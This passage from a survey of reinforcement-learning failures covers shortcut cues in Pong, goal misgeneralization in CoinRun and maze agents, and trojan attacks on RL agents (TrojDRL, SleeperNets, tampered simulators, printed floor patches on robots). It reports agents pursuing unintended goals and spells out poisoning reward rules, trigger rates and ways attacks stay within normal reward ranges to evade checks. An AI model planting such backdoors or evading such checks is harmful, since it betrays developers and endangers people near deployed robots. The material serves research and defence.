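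More recent work also supports the objection. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) shifted the contents of the screen by trimming some of the empty border. The objects kept their positions relative to one another and no cue lost its meaning, but PPO agents that learned from images lost 88% of their score. Agents that received each object's position relative to their own character lost 5% or less, as expected, because the shift doesn't change their input.

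The same study also seems to weaken the 2025 result. On ten HackAtari variants, including Pong with an invisible opponent, image-based PPO lost only 7%. But most of the variants differed from those behind the 2025 result, and the 7% is an interquartile mean, so the agents could have collapsed in Pong without changing it much. The researchers also set the zero point of their scale at the lowest possible score instead of the random-play score, which makes some drops look smaller. In *Boxing*, where the lowest score is −100, a fall from 99 to 57 would be a 21% loss on their scale and a 43% loss on the 2025 scale.

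The evidence for a shortcut is stronger in Pong than in the other games. Freezing the opponent leaves the ball, the agent's paddle and all the colours unchanged, and PPO can learn to play this variant. The decision tree also shows one agent using the opponent's paddle directly. The evidence for the image-based agents is still indirect, though, because a frozen paddle creates scenes that never occur in training, such as a ball at the bottom of the screen with the opponent at the top. These scenes could make a network play badly even if it was following the ball.

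Recording where the agent moves could show whether it is following the opponent's frozen paddle or is just confused. An agent that follows the opponent should stop level with the paddle, while a confused one would have no reason to. A second test is to compare changes that preserve the cue with changes that break it. *JAXtari* (2026), a version of the Atari games designed to be easy to modify, includes suitable variants of Pong. One shifts the opponent sideways, which alters the image but leaves the opponent's height as informative as before. Another makes the opponent move at random, which destroys the cue. An agent that relies on the shortcut should play much better with the sideways shift than with the random movement.

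### Deleting the paddle from a concept-bottleneck agent

The most direct remedy is to stop the agent from using the opponent's paddle as a cue. This is difficult with an ordinary network, where information about the paddle is spread over many weights. SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) make it easy because every decision has to pass through a list of human-readable quantities.

A SCoBot works in three stages:

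image → objects → relations → action

The first stage lists the objects in the image with properties such as position and size. The second uses fixed formulas to compute relations from these objects, such as the vertical distance between the ball and the agent's paddle. The third chooses an action based on these relations. The researchers use reinforcement learning to train a small neural network for this stage, then convert it into a decision tree. A person can delete an object or a relation before training so that the agent has to learn without it.

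Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects that SCoBots use to play Pong. In ordinary Pong, the edited SCoBots scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots with the full list and 16.4 for image-based PPO agents, so the deletion did not measurably hurt performance. When the opponent was invisible, the edited SCoBots could still play, while the other two kinds of agent dropped to about the level of random play. The edited SCoBots could not see the opponent, but they learned to return the ball at steep angles that the opponent struggled to reach.

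This success depended on someone recognizing the bad cue, which the readable tree made much easier. It also depended on the agent being able to win without seeing the opponent's paddle. In a game where the agent needed to see its opponent, deleting it would remove necessary information along with the shortcut. The relative positions that Derstroff and colleagues use would not solve this problem either, since they include the height difference between the two paddles, which the tree had relied on.

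SCoBots also need a reliable list of objects. In these experiments, the list came from the game's memory and was nearly perfect, so the researchers simulated a worse detector by hiding 5% of the objects and adding errors of about 3 pixels to the positions. Versions that kept the neural network in the last stage still learned about as well as before in every game except *Kangaroo*. Mazes are a more serious problem, because a list of objects and distances does not describe which paths are open.

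### Boosted trees and a misleading red box

Another approach is to use a kind of model that may be less inclined to learn shortcuts, so that nobody has to identify the cue first. Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal (2025), in *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the neural network with a large collection of small decision trees. Each tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about single features of the observation, and the policy comes from the sum of their outputs:

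F(s) = F₀ + ε·(h₁(s) + h₂(s) + …)

F₀ is the starting function, each h is a tree and ε is the learning rate. After a batch of experience, the algorithm calculates how the outputs should change to increase the return. It fits a new tree to those changes and adds it to the sum.

The researchers tested for shortcuts in MiniGrid, a simple world of square tiles. A room contains a red, a green and a blue ball in random places, and the agent gets an instruction to pick up one of them. A red box may also be next to the correct ball or a wrong one. When the box is next to the correct ball, an agent can succeed by looking for the box and ignoring the instruction. An agent that learns this shortcut will go to the wrong ball when the box is next to that ball instead, and will have nothing to follow when the box is absent.

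The trees earned more reward than a neural network in all three arrangements, familiar and unfamiliar. The researchers examined one successful run by each agent with SHAP, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to a decision. The target was the red ball, which was next to the red box. For the trees, the target contributed most to the decision to pick it up, followed by the instruction. For the network, the instruction counted against the correct action, and the tiles around the target had a large influence. This is consistent with the network using a shortcut, but a single run is weak evidence of what it does in general.

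Fuhrer and colleagues also placed an extra object at random, so that its position revealed nothing about the target. The network did worse even when the object was a purple box, which shared neither colour nor shape with the balls. It did worse still with a purple ball or a red box. The trees learned the task with every object, using 5 million training steps compared with the network's 20 million. Since the extra object predicted nothing, the network probably struggled in MiniGrid partly because it had difficulty with clutter in general, rather than only because it relied on a misleading cue.

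The trees and the network also received different inputs. The trees received each tile's content as a single category, such as "red ball", while the network received separate codes for colour, type and state. A red ball and a red box therefore shared part of their code for the network but were unrelated categories for the trees. This difference in encoding may explain some of the trees' advantage, and a fairer test would give both models the same categories.

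Boosted trees would not be an easy fix for Pong either. Fuhrer and colleagues tried them on Atari games, using the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input, and the trees did worse than neural networks in most of the games. A tree splits on one feature at a time, which works well when a single feature represents "red ball" but poorly when the useful information is spread over many bytes or pixels.

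## CoinRun agents that ignore the coin, and agents that pick goals by colour

The Pong agents in the previous section played badly once the opponent's paddle froze, so it was hard to tell whether they were following the paddle or just failing in an unfamiliar situation. Agents trained on the platform game CoinRun are easier to interpret, because they still play skilfully when the cue no longer coincides with the reward. A character starts at the left of a level, has to get past monsters and lava, and earns its only reward by touching a coin, which is always at the far right end. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on new levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally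 ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent did collect some coins by running into them. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and its agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that ignored the screen and chose at random between three ways of moving right did almost as well, at 55.50%. The researchers attributed the difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

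Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. The more often they moved the coin, the less often the agent ran past it in the test. Their blog post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) discusses the results, and a commenter there, adamShimi, noted that moving just 2% of the coins had cut this failure to about a third. But the agents also died or got stuck more often. The commenter guessed that a few moved coins teach an agent that running right is not enough before it can do anything better.

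### Keeping a skill but pursuing the wrong goal

Koch and colleagues count these two outcomes separately. An agent that dies or gets stuck has failed to carry its skill over to the new levels, while one that gets past every obstacle and leaves the coin behind has kept its skill but used it to pursue something other than the coin. They first called the second outcome an objective robustness failure, then renamed it goal misgeneralization in the 2022 version of their paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralization.

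They argue that goal misgeneralization is potentially more dangerous than incompetence. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but an agent that pursues the wrong goal can do more harm the more capable it is. Some ordinary remedies may also backfire. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), if a policy plans ahead with a faulty idea of what is rewarding, better predictions of the world could help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

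The CoinRun agent's exact goal is less clear. PPO trains a critic, which estimates the value V, alongside the policy. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no detectable difference. Koch and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. An agent seeking the highest critic estimate would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned something closer to "move right".

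An earlier study of a different CoinRun agent seemed to show that its critic attributed value to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco ran that agent on levels where the coin had been moved, it ignored the coin too. An attribution map made only on training levels, where the coin is always by the wall, would have wrongly suggested that the agent had learned to pursue the coin.

### Corners, keys and gems

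In a maze version of the experiment, the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When Koch and colleagues moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway. They suggest that agents in both games learned to pursue a position rather than the reward object because this allows a policy that is simple in terms of actions. This explanation is more convincing for CoinRun than for a maze, where walls force detours.

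A third task shows that the cue doesn't have to match the reward perfectly. The agent collected keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so looking for keys was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the corner of the screen.

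To rule out position, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a random place, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. The agent always went to the star, except when it occasionally got stuck in a corner. In the 2022 version, the training object was a yellow line, and the agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Both results suggest the agents had learned to look for yellow.

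### One colour channel and a thousand random seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this explanation with over 1,000 agents and more than 10 million episodes. They first found that the original test was flawed because shrinking the image for the network made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They therefore redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, which also cut a training run from 40 GPU hours to 40 minutes.

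The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Each agent then played 1,000 test levels. Trained agents reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for random movement, so a loss of skill was easy to spot. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

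Most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When the line was green, however, many agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem, and most kept their skill. The reason lies in how the network receives colour. An image reaches it as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
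|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | bright | bright | dark |
| Yellow gem | bright | bright | dark |
| Red line | bright | dark | dark |
| Green line | dark | bright | dark |

An agent can find the yellow line through the red channel or the green one. If it uses only green, a red line is hard to see, so the agent goes to the yellow gem and appears to choose by colour. When the same agent chooses between a green line and a yellow gem, both are bright, so it presumably picks the line, whose shape is familiar, and appears to choose by shape.

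The red and green lines may have given different results because the background textures in the mazes were not spread evenly over the three colour channels. With plain black backgrounds, the results were more alike. When agents chose between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference. But colour channels don't fully explain the agents' preferences. An agent's preference between the red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which is hard to explain by a single channel.

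These experiments illustrate underspecification, in which many different policies do equally well in training and something other than the task determines which one the agent learns. In the two-door room, the relative strength of the two inputs determined the policy, while here the random seed could determine it. Testing one trained agent therefore may not show how another agent trained the same way would behave.

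Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who trained and tested 20 agents would have a 96% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in one agent in 512.

Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite preference in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes and tested each one on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour. They attribute this to their convolutional image network, but Koch and colleagues also used one, so that cannot be the full explanation, and neither preference looks like a general rule.

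Brown and Young also built a simple model of how such preferences form. It treats an object's value as the sum of its features' values, and training on an object raises the values of its features. If features do not affect one another, each gains value in proportion to the square of its salience, meaning how strongly the network responds to it in learning. The lamp and the sliver in the two-door room followed the same rule. The full model lets features affect one another and has 57 fitted parameters shared across 298 agents. When fitted only to agents trained on one goal, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals in sequence.

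### Cues that an agent's own behaviour creates

In CoinRun and the mazes, the experimenters built the misleading correlation into the levels. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes how an agent can create such a correlation itself, an effect called policy confounding. As training goes on, the agent settles into a routine and sees the same few situations repeatedly, so an irrelevant observation can become a reliable guide to reward within that routine.

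The main example is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. A signal at the start shows which goal is correct and then disappears, but the agent can remember it. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. Suppose both signals are equally likely, and the agent takes the upper path with probability p after green and the lower path with probability p after purple. If it is on the upper path, the probability that the signal was green is also p. The agent's location therefore gives no information about the signal at p = 0.5, but is as informative as the signal at p = 1, where the network can ignore the signal without losing any reward.

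To define policy confounding, Suau and colleagues compare what the agent observes with what would happen under an intervention. Let Φ(s) be the part of state s that the agent uses, in this case its location. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch occurs in the predictions of the next state. The left side is the reward in the situations that the policy actually visits. On the right, "do" means placing the agent at that location regardless of how it would normally get there. Under the settled policy, arriving at the green goal always gives +1. An agent placed there by someone else would get +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

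The researchers tested this by adding a patch of ice that slides the agent from one path to the other. PPO agents did better on the icy maze early in training, then worse as they settled into a routine. The timer in *Sonic the Hedgehog* is a related case, because it indicates the character's position only if the agent always runs the level the same way.

Training on more varied experience reduced the problem. DQN, which learns from stored past play, handled the ice well when it kept its last 100,000 steps but not when it kept only 10,000. The smaller store was enough if the agent continued to take random actions 10% of the time. PPO also handled the ice well when random actions replaced 20% of its own. But random actions didn't solve the problem in another gridworld, Key2Door, where the agent has to fetch a key from one end of a corridor and open a door at the other.

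In Key2Door, every training episode starts near the key, so an agent that reaches the door almost always has it. The test starts the agent near the door without the key. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, used this task to show that training on advantages, rather than Q-values, can help an agent keep paying attention to the key. The table shows what happens just before the door if the value estimate is based on location alone:

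| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of having the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

As the policy improves, the training data fill up with cases in which the agent has the key. The advantage in these cases shrinks towards zero, so each one barely changes the network. A case without the key is rare but has a large effect. With Q-values it is the other way round, because moving right always counts as 1 with the key and 0 without it. Suau derived a general formula for this effect:

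A = (1 − P)(Q − Q̃)

P is the probability of this state and action among all those the agent's representation treats as the same state, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the others. The more common a case is, the closer 1 − P is to zero.

PPO normally uses advantages, but most versions rescale them within each batch of training data, which can make tiny advantages large. Suau found that PPO agents coped with altered versions of three gridworlds when trained on advantages without this rescaling. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q-values in two of the three gridworlds. All three were designed to expose policy confounding, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks.

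### Whether these agents have goals

Suau and colleagues say that their agents learn a habit, while Koch and colleagues say that the CoinRun agent has a goal. The disagreement is partly about words. Koch and colleagues use "goal" in the sense of the intentional stance, a philosophical idea that a system has a goal if describing it that way helps predict its behaviour. They don't assume that the network represents the goal anywhere. Jacob Hilton, first author on the earlier CoinRun study, agreed in a comment on the blog post that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

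The description is useful because it correctly predicts that the agent will get past obstacles it has never seen. But when the wall was permeable, the agent didn't stop when it reached the end, which counts against this particular goal. "Moves right and avoids danger" predicts its behaviour at least as well and sounds more like a habit.

Koch and colleagues also tried to measure the distinction. They calculated how well two kinds of explanation predicted a given route through a gridworld. An "agent" explanation assumes that the route leads towards some goal square, with occasional random moves. A "device" explanation assumes a fixed response to whatever type of square is directly ahead. The probability of the agent explanation was 0.9999 for routes that led to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for routes that wandered at random until they met a memorized path.

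The researchers generated these routes by rule rather than taking them from trained agents, so the test checks the definition, not the CoinRun result. The test also depends on what a device can observe, because a device that knew its position could follow the same routes to the old location by habit, though it would need a separate response for each square. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

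Brown and Young's agents provide some evidence for goals. If the agents pursued objects in a consistent order of preference, a single score per object should predict their choices, and such scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of held-out pairs. But a network that merely responds more strongly to some shapes and colours than to others would also choose consistently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses a more demanding concept, "internally-represented goals", which requires something in the network to function as a goal, even if only implicitly. Consistent choices are weak evidence for goals of this kind, as is any evidence from behaviour alone.

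An ordinary loss of skill can also be labelled goal misgeneralization. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) applies the term to an agent trained in a gridworld where the goal was always in the top right corner. The agent's policy was a readable decision tree, so one could see before any test that it had not learned the general task. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. Under Koch and colleagues' distinction, this looks more like a failure of capability than goal misgeneralization.

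### Choosing training levels that separate the goals

The most direct remedy is to include training levels in which the cue and the reward are in different places. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many such levels are needed in three gridworlds similar to those of Koch and colleagues. With ordinary random sampling, agents went to the corner instead of the cheese until about 10% of the levels placed the cheese outside the corner. The keys-and-chests task also needed about 10%. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough.

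A more efficient method is to look for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that its return falls far short of the best possible. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so this method will keep giving it levels where the cheese is somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training brings the worst-case regret within ε of the lowest achievable, the agent's return will be within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. This holds however rare the informative levels are in the original mix.

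Real training methods only approximate this. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The strongest method also made small edits to levels and calculated regret exactly by solving each maze. It worked in all three gridworlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Exact regret is seldom available outside such simple worlds. When the same method had to estimate the best possible return from the highest return the agent had achieved so far, it did worse than ordinary random sampling on keys and chests. The estimates were unreliable because high returns were hard to get by chance in levels with few chests.

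All of this assumes that developers can create informative levels and reward the agent correctly in them. Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid the need for new rewards with ACE, a proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI. ACE compared unlabelled images from 50 levels with moved coins against the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. After a person picked the second, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps and got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. Without the person's choice, the agent pursued both goals and got the coin in 65.42%.

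Correcting an agent after it has learned the wrong goal may be harder than varying its levels from the start. Brown and Young found that agents kept preferences from a first stage of training after a second stage with a different goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal's other feature. For example, an agent trained to seek red crosses and then red rings would value rings less than one trained to seek blue crosses and then red rings, because red already led it to the right object.

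## The first trojaned Atari agents, triggered by a small grey square

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games normally except when a 3-by-3-pixel grey square appeared in the top left corner of the screen. The reward in training favoured responding to this cue, whereas agents in the CoinRun and maze experiments gained nothing in training by following the wrong cue. The study came out as a preprint in 2019, with results for six games, and as a conference paper in 2020, with results for five.

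They define a successful trojan as one that keeps the agent's return close to a normal agent's when the square is absent and lowers it sharply when the square is present. They also require that the square not change how a normal agent plays, so that a drop in return can't be explained by the unfamiliar image alone. An earlier trojan, planted in navigation agents with memory, had sometimes activated with no trigger in view.

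The study considers two attackers. The strong one runs the training, as a cloud company might for a customer, and can change the frames, the agent's actions and the rewards. The weak one has tampered only with the environment, for instance by hacking the simulator, and can change frames and rewards but not actions. Neither changes the network's design or the training algorithm.

### Why the agent learns the square

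The agents trained with a version of A3C, which uses a critic and advantages, as PPO does. To make an agent move right in frames where the square appears, an attacker has to give that action a high advantage in those frames.

To teach the agent the target action, the reward must depend on what the agent does in a marked frame. If every action earned +1, the critic would learn that marked frames are worth +1, and no action would be better than average. Kiourti and colleagues therefore gave +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. If the agent takes the target action in half of the marked frames, and we ignore later rewards, the critic's value estimate V is 0, so the target action has an advantage of +1 and the others −1. When the researchers kept the +1 in Breakout but dropped the −1, the attack failed.

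They also tested an untargeted attack, which disrupts play without aiming for any particular action. It gives random actions in marked frames a reward of +1, so every action seems equally good there. The agent learns to act almost at random when it sees the square.

In the conference paper, marking 20,000 of 80 million frames (0.025%) was enough to plant a target action in all five games. The untargeted attack needed between 80,000 and 320,000 marked frames. Both shares are far below the 10% to 20% that Ashcraft and Karra used. In the two-door room, a rare trigger was hard to learn because the policy seldom tried the attacker's action. The strong attacker here avoids this problem by choosing the agent's action. The weak attacker has to wait for the agent to try the target action, but this happens often in Breakout because the game has only four actions and the marked frames begin early in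 training, when the agent still acts almost at random. Each marked frame also immediately brings the largest reward or penalty the scaled game allows.

The marked frames had to be spread throughout training. The Breakout attack failed when all 20,000 came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Marking a million frames also failed, because the agent no longer learned to play the game.

### From the square to a lost life

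The trained agents chose the target action in 99% to 100% of marked frames. To measure the damage, Kiourti and colleagues picked a random moment in a game, added the square to every frame from then on and counted the steps until the agent lost a life. The table gives the averages:

| Game | Strong attacker | Weak attacker | Untargeted attack | Normal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 | 27 | 32 | 822 |
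| Q*bert | 34 | 35 | 68 | 570 |
| Seaquest | 33 | 40 | 124 | 274 |
| Space Invaders | 75 | 140 | 102 | 221 |
| Crazy Climber | 423 | 483 | 446 | 664 |

In Breakout, about 20 steps pass between one hit of the ball and the next, so the trojaned agent typically missed the first or second ball after the square appeared. It gained 1 point in that time, while the normal agent gained 250 before losing a life. In Crazy Climber, where the player scales a building, the number of steps before a fall varied so much that the difference between the agents means little. The difference in score is clearer, since the trojaned agents gained nothing and the normal agent gained 13,870 points. The square seems to have stopped the agents from climbing without making them fall much sooner.

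The *TrojDRL* preprint also reports 24 steps for the trojaned Breakout agent, but 723 for the normal one. The difference from the later paper is minor, since the normal agent's time there had a standard deviation of 300 steps. Pong appears only in the preprint, perhaps because players in Pong don't have lives.

### Why fixed rewards can fail

In marked states, TrojDRL fixes the reward at +c for the target action and −c for any other, with c = 1. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) used two tiny environments to prove that no value of c works in every environment, however many states the attacker marks.

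In the first, the target action makes the agent lose many later rewards. Suppose, for simplicity, that the target action ends the episode, while the alternative brings a reward of 1 at every later step. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the target action returns 1. The alternative returns −1 immediately and then 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, for a total of 8, so the best policy ignores the trigger. Raising c to 5 would make the attack work, since the target action would return 5 and the alternative 4. But at γ = 0.99 the later rewards are worth 99, and the attack would fail again.

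The second environment shows how fixed rewards can damage normal play. It has a fast path and a slow path to a finish, and the slow path passes through one more state. That state may carry the trigger and give the agent a chance to earn c. If the finish is worth 1 and a share β of states carry the trigger, the slow path is better when

βc > 1 − γ

With β = 0.5% and γ = 0.99, any c above 2 makes the slow path more rewarding, so the agent learns to take it even without the trigger.

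An attacker who uses fixed rewards may therefore have to choose between a c too small to teach the agent the trigger and one that harms normal play. Rathbun and colleagues saw this in Car Racing, a simple driving game. With c = 5, TrojDRL's agents took the target action in 18% of marked states and earned 96% of a normal agent's return. With c = 10, they took it in 73% but earned 27% of the return. Both results are averages over three training runs that differed widely.

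### What the SleeperNets rule guarantees

SleeperNets adjusts the reward to the situation. In a marked state, the agent gets

R′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

where a⁺ is the target action, 1[a = a⁺] is 1 if the agent takes it and 0 otherwise, and V(s′) is the value of the next state. Subtracting γV(s′) cancels the expected value of everything that happens later. In the first example, the alternative leads to later rewards worth 9, and the rule takes 9 away. The expected return from a marked state is therefore 1 for the target action and 0 for any other.

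If the policy takes the target action with probability p, the value of a marked state is p, and the target action's advantage is 1 − p, which stays positive until the agent takes that action every time. A second correction adjusts the reward one step earlier so that marked states don't change the value of clean ones. The agent therefore gains nothing by detouring through more marked states.

Rathbun and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal in the tampered environment's marked states exactly when it always takes the target action there. They also proved that it is optimal in the clean states exactly when it would be optimal in the original environment. The attacker's goals of controlling the agent and preserving its normal play therefore no longer conflict.

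These results describe optimal policies, so they apply to a real agent only to the extent that training finds one. The proof assumes that marked states never occur in the untampered environment, which excludes triggers made of natural objects, such as those of Ashcraft and colleagues. Rathbun and colleagues say that the attack can still work if such states are rare. The proof also assumes that each marked state corresponds to exactly one clean state. A grey square can break this assumption, because two frames that differ only under the square become identical. The rule also requires the value of every state, which an attacker can only estimate. SleeperNets estimates these values after each episode from the rewards that followed, which requires access to the training machine.

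Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on PPO agents in six environments. They compared it with a version of TrojDRL that leaves the agent's actions alone, and they report the best settings for each attack. "Return kept" is the agent's clean return as a share of a normal agent's:

| Environment | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success | SleeperNets return kept | TrojDRL return kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
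| Highway Merge | 100% | 57.2% | 99.0% | 91.4% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 86.7% | 96.5% | 81.3% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 73.0% | 97.0% | 26.6% |
| Breakout | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 97.7% |
| Q*bert | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |

Car Racing gives the best evidence for the theory. With c = 10, SleeperNets succeeded in 22% of marked states when it subtracted none of the later value, 74% when it subtracted half and 100% when it subtracted all of it. In Breakout, the attack always succeeded regardless of how much it subtracted.

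The success rates come from clean episodes with the trigger added to every state, and they don't measure harm. In the trading task, for example, the target action bets everything on a fall in Bitcoin's price, but the agent can reverse the bet the next day.

Success rates for the same attack also vary between research groups. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) ran TrojDRL on six Atari games. Its success rate was 98.9% in Pong but only 26.9% in Breakout, where choosing at random among the game's four actions would give 25%.

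### Rewards outside the normal range

SleeperNets can produce conspicuous rewards. In the first example, the agent receives −9 where rewards are normally 0 or 1, and at γ = 0.99 it would receive −99. The same researchers examined this weakness in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024). In Q*bert, where rewards normally lie between 0 and 1, the two attacks produced rewards from −5 to +6. A program that flags any reward outside the normal range would catch this tampering without false alarms.

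Attacks that had to stay within the normal range often failed. With 0.3% of steps marked in *Frogger*, SleeperNets succeeded in 0% of triggered cases and TrojDRL in 4%. In *Breakout*, with 0.1% marked, both succeeded at least 99% of the time. The researchers suggest that *Breakout* is easy to attack because single actions seldom matter there, whereas one wrong step in *Frogger* can be fatal. TrojDRL's early success may therefore be partly due to the choice of games.

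A range check is not a complete defence, however. The paper also presents an attack that keeps rewards within the range and falsifies the training record of the agent's actions. It reached 100% in five of seven environments.

### A simulator that never touches the reward

Many robotics simulators only receive an action and return the next state, while the developer's own code computes the reward. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that a tampered simulator can plant a trojan even without controlling the reward. If the agent does not take the target action when the trigger appears, the simulator briefly replaces its actions with random ones. Acting at random is a bad strategy in almost any task, so ignoring the trigger lowers the agent's return, and the target action again has the higher advantage. They proved that every optimal policy in the tampered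 simulator takes the target action in states with the trigger and plays optimally elsewhere, provided that random behaviour is never optimal in the original task.

This result qualifies Ashcraft and colleagues' view that changing the reward function seems mandatory. The reward function stays the same here, but the agent can still expect less reward after ignoring the trigger, because the simulator changes what happens next.

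In three simulated control tasks, the attack succeeded in 92.4% to 98.5% of marked states, and the agents' clean returns stayed close to normal. The trigger in these tasks was an extra number in the observation, so the results don't show whether an agent can detect a trigger in an image. In two other tasks, which used depth-camera images, a wheeled TurtleBot2 crossed an intersection and a Fetch robot carried a ball to a table. The success rates for these tasks, 92.3% and 93.2%, come from simulation.

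The researchers then moved the trained policies to real robots. With the trigger in view, the TurtleBot2 drove straight ahead and crashed, and the Fetch robot turned sharply and dropped the ball. The evidence consists of videos and speed records, which show that a trojan can still work on real robots but not how reliably.

The tampering would be hard to notice during training because many simulators add random disturbances to make agents more robust. Rathbun and colleagues recommend using in-house or open-source simulators, whose code developers can inspect, though they warn that inspection can miss tampering.

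### Printed patches on a real floor

In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured success rates on a physical robot, a TurtleBot3 that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The trigger was a small printed patch on the floor. The robot's policy received a camera image and 36 distance readings from a laser scanner (LiDAR). An attacker can put a patch in front of the camera but cannot control the distance readings, which change with the robot's position, so the network receives the same patch as part of a different observation each time.

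The older attacks were much less reliable here than in simulation. TrojDRL made the robot carry out the target behaviour in 34.5% of trials and SleeperNets in 21.3%. BadRL, which marks only the training states that matter most, reached 57.0%. Huang and colleagues' attack reached 83.5% when it varied the patch's appearance during training, but only 43.4% with a single fixed patch design. When no patch was present, the trojaned robot completed the task in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for one without the trojan.

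Huang and colleagues blame the distance readings for the older attacks' poor results. This is plausible, but they didn't test a robot without the laser scanner. Changes in lighting and viewing angle also matter, since their attack fell to 56.7% when training did not simulate them. The results cover one type of robot and one task. The attack also marked 5% of the training steps, 200 times the share that TrojDRL needed in Atari games.

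### How realistic the attackers are

Vyas and colleagues argue that earlier attacks are "highly impractical beyond academic settings" because they need so much access. For example, an outsider using SleeperNets would have to break into the training machine and change its data during training. In 2026, Rathbun and colleagues, who developed SleeperNets, also called it unrealistic to assume this kind of access.

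The objection is strong when a company trains its agents on its own machines with its own simulator, but much weaker when someone else does the training, because a contractor or cloud provider already controls the frames, actions and rewards. Kiourti and colleagues present their results as a case against outsourcing. Their weak attacker also did almost as well as the strong one in Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest, so tampering with the environment alone can be enough.

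Developers who download trained agents from a public repository face a similar risk, even if the agents were trained securely. Vyas and colleagues planted trojans in trained Atari agents by changing their weights, without any training data, and reached success rates of 99% to 100% in six games. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) studies the same risk in agents built on language models and treats released weights as one of three routes of attack, along with supplied training data and tampered environments.

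These studies show that such attacks are possible, but the researchers attacked only their own agents. The real incidents that Vyas and colleagues cite, such as the malicious software package torchtriton, involved ordinary software rather than trojaned agents.

An attacker also needs some access to the agent once it is in use, to show it the trigger. Anyone who can add a grey square to the frames may be able to cause harm without a trojan, whereas an attacker with a printed patch only has to place it on the floor. But Huang and colleagues' attack also trains the policy directly towards the target behaviour, which requires control of the training process. Their attack, the most reliable of those they tested on the TurtleBot3, is therefore mainly a danger to people who let others train their robots.

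## The TrojAI contests to detect trojaned gridworld and navigation agents

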